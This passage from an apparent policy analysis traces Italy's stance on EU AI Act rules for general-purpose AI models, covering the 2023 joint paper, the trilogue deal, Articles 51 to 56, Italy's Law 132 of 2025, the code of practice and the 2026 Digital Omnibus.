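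The presidency had also included ideas from the joint paper in its draft. A provider could show that it met its duties by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. A provider that didn't follow the code would have to show compliance in another way, and could rely on "self- or co-regulatory instruments". A footnote called for a passage on using model cards as documentation. The required documentation included the number of parameters, the intended tasks and, where applicable, red-teaming, all of which the three governments had listed as possible contents of a model card. DLA Piper describes the codes of practice in a November compromise draft as a response to the joint paper.

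### Did Italy change its mind?

The ambassadors discussed the text on Friday 1 December. Table.Media reported that France still opposed strict rules and wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were "somewhat more flexible". It added that Germany and Italy had supported the French position in the joint paper. This suggests that one or both had softened, but Table.Media did not say so outright. The presidency was confident that it could bring all three countries back behind a common mandate.

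The ambassadors approved a revised mandate the same day, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reports. On 5 December, Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who led the talks for the Council, said the governments had "aligned" their positions and given her enough flexibility to negotiate. But Eunews' *Spanish presidency wants to close the European AI Act trilogues today* (2023), which quotes her, described foundation models as the main obstacle and named Italy among the countries responsible.

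Italy did not prevent the presidency from negotiating on binding duties. The concessions on codes and model cards may have persuaded it, or it may have gone along with a majority while keeping its objections. No Italian statement from these days makes clear which, and the reports do not show whether Italy shifted its position before France did.

### Three days in December

The trilogue began at about 15:30 on Wednesday 6 December. Minutes earlier, Benifei had told an audience by video link that there was "moderate optimism". He named two serious disagreements with the Council, over safety checks for the most powerful models and safeguards on surveillance. Baccini (2023) reported in *22 hours not enough* that the negotiators stopped after 22 hours with an agreement in principle on models but not on policing.

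Negotiators settled the dispute over models by early Thursday. Providers of general-purpose AI would have to publish detailed summaries of their training content, and the Commission would keep a list of models with systemic risk, according to a document that Reuters saw and IAPP (2023) described. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* adds that the deal was close to a compromise the Commission had proposed. It included the codes the three governments had asked for, but as a complement to legal rules. The Parliament obtained reporting on energy consumption.

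The negotiations on policing took longer because the two sides still disagreed about banning live facial recognition. On Thursday, the Parliament's negotiators came under pressure to accept a package very close to the Council's position. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now called the package "an absolute disgrace". Benifei was willing to allow some exceptions only with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". The talks resumed on Friday morning and ended late that evening, after about 36 hours of negotiation in total, according to Eunews.

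The order of the talks may have helped the Parliament on foundation models. Its negotiators secured binding rules before the hardest bargaining over policing began, so they did not have to trade one issue for the other on the final day. It is not known whether anyone had already linked the two in private.

### The joint paper and the final law

The rules adopted in 2024 for general-purpose AI models are in Articles 51 to 56 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and Article 101 sets the fines. The table compares both with what the three governments had proposed.

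| | Joint paper | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Self-regulation, with the model card as the only mandatory element | Binding duties for all providers (Article 53) and more for models with systemic risk (Article 55) |
| Documentation | A model card based on industry practice | Technical documentation, information for companies building on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content (Article 53) |
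| Tiers | None | Two, with systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ training operations (Article 51) |
| Codes | A code of conduct in place of legal duties | A voluntary code of practice that helps providers show they meet their duties (Article 56) |
| Fines | None at first, and later only after repeated breaches and an impact assessment | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

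The final law's computing threshold is ten times lower than the one in Spain's draft of 28 November. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have been below the draft's threshold but is above the final one. Under Article 52, its developer must notify the Commission and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the upper tier.

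Providers in that tier must test their models, including by red-teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Genna (2024) argues in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that the criteria for systemic risk are vague enough to let the Commission conduct industrial policy through its choice of models. This partly supports the three governments' call for clear definitions, although their own definitions were no clearer.

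For ordinary models, the law is closer to the joint paper than the table may suggest. Genna, a lawyer working in Rome and Brussels, describes the duties of these models' providers as mere transparency obligations that should not seriously hinder development. The Spanish draft required every provider to evaluate its model, but negotiators kept this requirement only for models with systemic risk. Providers of free and open-source models have lighter duties unless their models pose systemic risks. Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU (Article 54).

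The Milan bank whose model leaks personal data would be better protected than under the joint paper, but not fully. The developer would have to give it enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits, and a known tendency to reveal personal data is arguably such a limit. If the developer refused, the Commission could demand documents and impose a fine. But Article 55's requirements to carry out red-teaming and reduce the systemic risks found would apply only if the model posed a systemic risk.

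### Italy's first reaction

The governments still had to approve the deal. When the presidency presented it to the ambassadors in December, Italy, France, Germany, Poland, Hungary and Finland reportedly wanted to see the full text before deciding how much work remained. According to ANSA's *6 EU states including Italy put brakes on AI rules* (2023), citing unnamed sources, the sensitive points included general-purpose models, policing, military exemptions and the Commission's large role in enforcement. ANSA does not say which of these worried Italy. Together, the six countries could have blocked the law, but all 27 ambassadors approved it in February 2024 (Briganti, *EU countries reach agreement on AI*, 2024).

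Urso and Butti had been more welcoming in their joint statement of 9 December. They hoped the law would encourage investment by "national and European companies", according to Decode39's *Rome welcomes AI Act, vows to push for human-centric regulation*. They also wanted it to respect citizens' rights and "the prerogatives of Member States to safeguard the national interest". The last phrase recalls Italy's support for the national security exclusion. The governments had won much more on that issue than Italy, France and Germany had on foundation models.

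## Where has Italy stood on general-purpose AI rules since the deal?

In January 2024 Italy was still unhappy with the deal's rules for general-purpose AI models, but it did not try to stop the law. Belgium, which had taken over the Council presidency from Spain, presented the full text on 24 January. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in Euractiv that Belgium told the other governments to accept or reject the text as it stood, because significant changes could have endangered the agreement with the Parliament.

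France led the resistance. It tried to delay the ambassadors' vote and looked for allies to help it win concessions or reject the deal. Italy's role is less clear. *EU member states approve final wording of AI Act*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, mentions reports that France, Germany, Italy and Austria all wanted last-minute changes. But *Council to vote on EU AI Act* (2024), by the digital rights network EDRi, names only France and Germany as having tried to form a blocking minority. Most likely Italy complained about the text but did not help organise a blocking minority.

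Germany gave up first. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, was isolated within the governing coalition, and on 30 January he announced that Germany would accept the law. France and Italy together had about 28.5% of the EU's population on the previous year's figures. They could still have blocked the law with two more states, such as Poland and Hungary, which had also hesitated in December. Without Italy, France would have needed partners with almost 20% of the population, more than Spain and Poland have together.

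Italy decided not to oppose the law. Bertuzzi explains that Italy had no leading AI start-up to defend and wanted to "avoid drama" while it chaired the G7, where AI was a major topic. He names no Italian source for this, but it is plausible because Italy was due to host the G7's technology ministers six weeks later, and a fight over Europe's own AI law would have been awkward.

All 27 ambassadors approved the text on 2 February. In return, France obtained regular updates of the threshold for systemic risk and a passage on trade secrets, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The same report mentions that Italy "had also expressed fears" but mentions no concession to Rome. Austria and Slovakia put their concerns in statements for the record.

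After the deal, Butti, the innovation undersecretary, presented the outcome as what Italy had wanted all along. He praised "the decisive contribution of Italy and the Meloni government", Briganti reported. He said the aim had been for all AI applications, "including cutting-edge generative models", to operate under simple and rigorous rules. Eleven weeks earlier, Italy had signed a paper against binding rules for those models. Butti's statement could just about fit the joint paper, since he spoke of applications, but the paper's proposed code, with no initial sanctions, was hardly rigorous.

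Ministers adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024 without debate. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2024) record no vote against it, though they do record Hungary's votes against some energy laws at the same meeting. European Newsroom's *EU first in the world to tackle artificial intelligence with landmark regulation* describes the approval as unanimous. France and Austria attached statements to the minutes. In its statement, France asked for flexible implementation, particularly in deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Italy and Germany, the other two governments behind the joint paper, attached no statements.

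### Meudon and the G7

Between those two votes, Urso met Habeck and Le Maire again, on 8 April 2024 at Meudon, near Paris. In their joint statement, included in the French Ministry of the Economy's *France, Italy and Germany call to foster the development of green and digital technologies* (2024), the ministers called on the EU to remove overlapping rules and cut reporting duties "way beyond" the Commission's target of 25%. They also wanted companies with 250 to 500 employees to get some of the exemptions that smaller firms already had.

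The ministers mentioned AI only as something to fund, "from chips to computing capacity and large models", and did not mention the AI Act or codes of conduct. The Parliament had approved the Act in March, so the ministers had little left to negotiate. Urso's own remarks were about smaller firms, simpler rules and European money for new technology.

Voluntary codes remained on Italy's agenda at the G7. Urso and Butti chaired a meeting of technology ministers in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March. Much of the resulting declaration concerned AI in public services. But according to the Italian Department for Digital Transformation's *G7* (2024), the Italian presidency also committed to developing ways to monitor the "voluntary adoption" of the Hiroshima code for AI developers.

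Butti also signed the *Trento AI Declaration* with Japanese and Canadian officials and 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha are not on the list. The signatories supported further work with the OECD and others on the details of a framework for implementing the code, but set no deadline and proposed no penalties. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies publicly answer questions about how they manage risks.

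Urso had promised a leap forward on the Hiroshima process, but the questionnaire was a modest step. Like the joint paper, the scheme relies on disclosure and reputation. However, Italy promoted it alongside an EU law it had just voted for, and the G7 includes countries the EU cannot bind, such as the United States and Japan. Italy's G7 work is therefore weak evidence that it still wanted a code instead of European rules.

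### Italy's own AI law

Meloni's cabinet approved an AI bill on 23 April 2024, and the government presented it to the Senate on 20 May, the day before the Council adopted the AI Act. After amendments in both chambers, it became Law 132 of 23 September 2025. The law covers health care, work, the courts, public administration and other fields, but contains little about general-purpose models.

Article 3(5), the law's main provision on general-purpose models, states that the law "non produce nuovi obblighi" (creates no new obligations) beyond those in the AI Act, either for these models or for AI systems. Italy's choice not to add obligations is only limited evidence of the government's preferences, because an EU regulation applies directly in every member state and the AI Act leaves governments little freedom to impose extra requirements on products it covers.

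Article 3(6) calls cybersecurity throughout the life cycle of AI systems and general-purpose models an "essential precondition" for respecting the Italian law's principles. The AI Act requires cybersecurity only for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. If Article 3(6) imposed a duty on developers of other general-purpose models, it would go further than the Act, which Article 3(5) rules out. Articles 3(5) and 3(6) are therefore consistent only if Article 3(6) states a principle and not a separate obligation.

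Anrò (2026), in a commentary on the law, argues that the principles in Article 3 become, or aspire to become, legal standards for judging how companies and public bodies develop and use AI. An Italian judge might, for instance, consult them when deciding whether a developer had been careless. It is unsettled how much weight a judge could give them without creating a new duty.

Burelli (2026) finds further problems in the drafting in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*. The Italian law repeatedly refers to AI "systems and models", but the only models the AI Act defines are general-purpose ones. Because the Italian law borrows the Act's definition, Burelli concludes that its "models" must also be general-purpose. Burelli also worries that by repeating the Act's aims, Italy may obscure that the obligations come from EU law. The EU's Court of Justice criticised Italy for a similar practice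 in 1973. The government's first draft required only respect for "European Union law". Parliament replaced this with an explicit duty to read the Italian law in line with the AI Act.

In a Camera dei deputati report on the bill, parliament's experts noted another inconsistency with the AI Act. Article 6 would have regulated where AI providers could locate their servers, although the Act contains no such requirement. The deputies removed that rule before the final vote.

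The law does change the penalties for some misuse of training data. Article 26 makes it a criminal offence in Italy to extract text or data from online works, including with AI, in breach of existing copyright limits. It requires nothing new of developers that already respect those limits.

The ban on extra duties also had support from the opposition. Deputati PD, the parliamentary group of Benifei's Democratic Party, called the principle indispensable if Italy was not to weigh down the race to develop AI. This was consistent with Benifei's fight for binding rules as a negotiator in Brussels. He wanted one strict set of rules for Europe, and a second Italian set would have added costs for companies in Italy.

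Butti defended the law in Da Rold's *Butti*, an interview from October 2025. He said that critics who saw only red tape made him smile, because such a powerful technology needed "confini" (boundaries). He also said that clear rules help start-ups. At an event in 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, he said that the government very much shared the AI Act's vision. These remarks are more favourable to regulation than the joint paper, but they concern AI law in general, not the duties on model developers.

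### Who supervises the models?

The Commission, not Italy's authorities, enforces those duties through its AI Office. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to do so. A developer usually offers the same model in all 27 EU countries, so separate national supervisors could reach different conclusions about it, and each country would need a team able to test the most advanced models. According to a Senato della Repubblica briefing from early 2024, the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, investigate reports of problems and ask developers to correct them.

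Law 132 gives two government agencies the main national roles. The Agency for Digital Italy handles notifications and testing schemes, while the National Cybersecurity Agency can carry out inspections. The Bank of Italy and other financial regulators oversee AI in their own sectors. Democratic Party (PD) deputies objected to giving these roles to government agencies and wanted a single independent authority. The dispute matters much less for general-purpose models than for products built on them, such as hiring software.

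If a model's developer refuses to give test results to a Milan bank that builds on the model, the bank can complain to the EU's AI Office under Article 89 of the Act. If an Italian authority is investigating the bank's product and cannot get information about the model, it can ask the Office to enforce access under Article 75. Italy's data protection authority has separate powers under privacy law, which it used in January 2025 to order the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

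The duties on general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *Democrazia, innovazione e legge sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including through fines, on 2 August 2026, so for the first year a developer could break the law without risking a fine under the Act. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

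### The code of practice

On 10 July 2025, the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted with companies, researchers and campaigners. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider, and its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, similar to the joint paper's model card. Developers do not have to publish the form. They keep it for the AI Office and give parts of it to companies building on the model.

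Signing is voluntary, and three Italian companies were among the early signatories:

- Almawave, which makes the Velvet language models and belongs to the Almaviva group, a signatory of the Trento declaration;
- Domyn, a Milan company formerly called iGenius that develops large models for banks and other regulated industries;
- Fastweb, a telecommunications company owned by Switzerland's Swisscom, which has trained an Italian language model.

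Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had wanted to protect, also signed the code, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused. The code has binding law behind it, and signing was probably the easiest way to comply, so the signatures do not prove that Mistral and Aleph Alpha welcomed the law.

Anthropic's dealings with the Commission show how the code works in practice. In spring 2026 the company briefed the Commission on Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had decided not to release it. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* explains that Anthropic, as a signatory, was already in regular contact with the AI Office and had to address such cybersecurity risks. Much of this cooperation would have been possible under a purely voluntary code, but since August 2026 the Commission can also compel a developer to cooperate.

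### Calls for delay and the Digital Omnibus

In September 2025 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission, called for pausing the rules for high-risk AI. He held no government office and was not speaking for Meloni. He did not ask to pause the duties on general-purpose models, which had taken effect the month before.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November. According to Burelli, it suggested moving the dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The talks broke down in spring 2026 over those products. The Parliament's centre-right, with German backing, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow the rules for their own sectors instead of the AI Act. The centre-left, which includes Benifei, and several governments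 objected. In Germany, Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Social Democratic partners also opposed the change.

The Future of Life Institute's account does not name the governments that resisted Germany, so it does not show which side Italy took. Italy had reasons to sympathise with the German plan. Urso had described Italy to the Senate as a manufacturing country, and at Meudon he had joined Germany in asking for an end to overlapping rules. But that general wish for simpler law does not show how Italy negotiated on machinery.

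Germany got part of what it wanted. The Council gave final approval in late June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The new law exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, but the Commission can add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the Act where sector law already has similar requirements. EUbusiness does not report how individual governments voted.

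The main change for general-purpose AI concerns supervision. When one company makes both a model and a product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office supervises the product too. The Omnibus clarifies this power and lists exceptions where national authorities remain responsible, including policing, border control, the courts and financial institutions. The Milan bank built its own tool on another company's model, so Italian authorities would supervise the tool in any case. If the bank instead bought a finished credit-scoring product from the model's developer, Italian authorities would probably supervise that too under the finance exception, while the Commission would still supervise the model.
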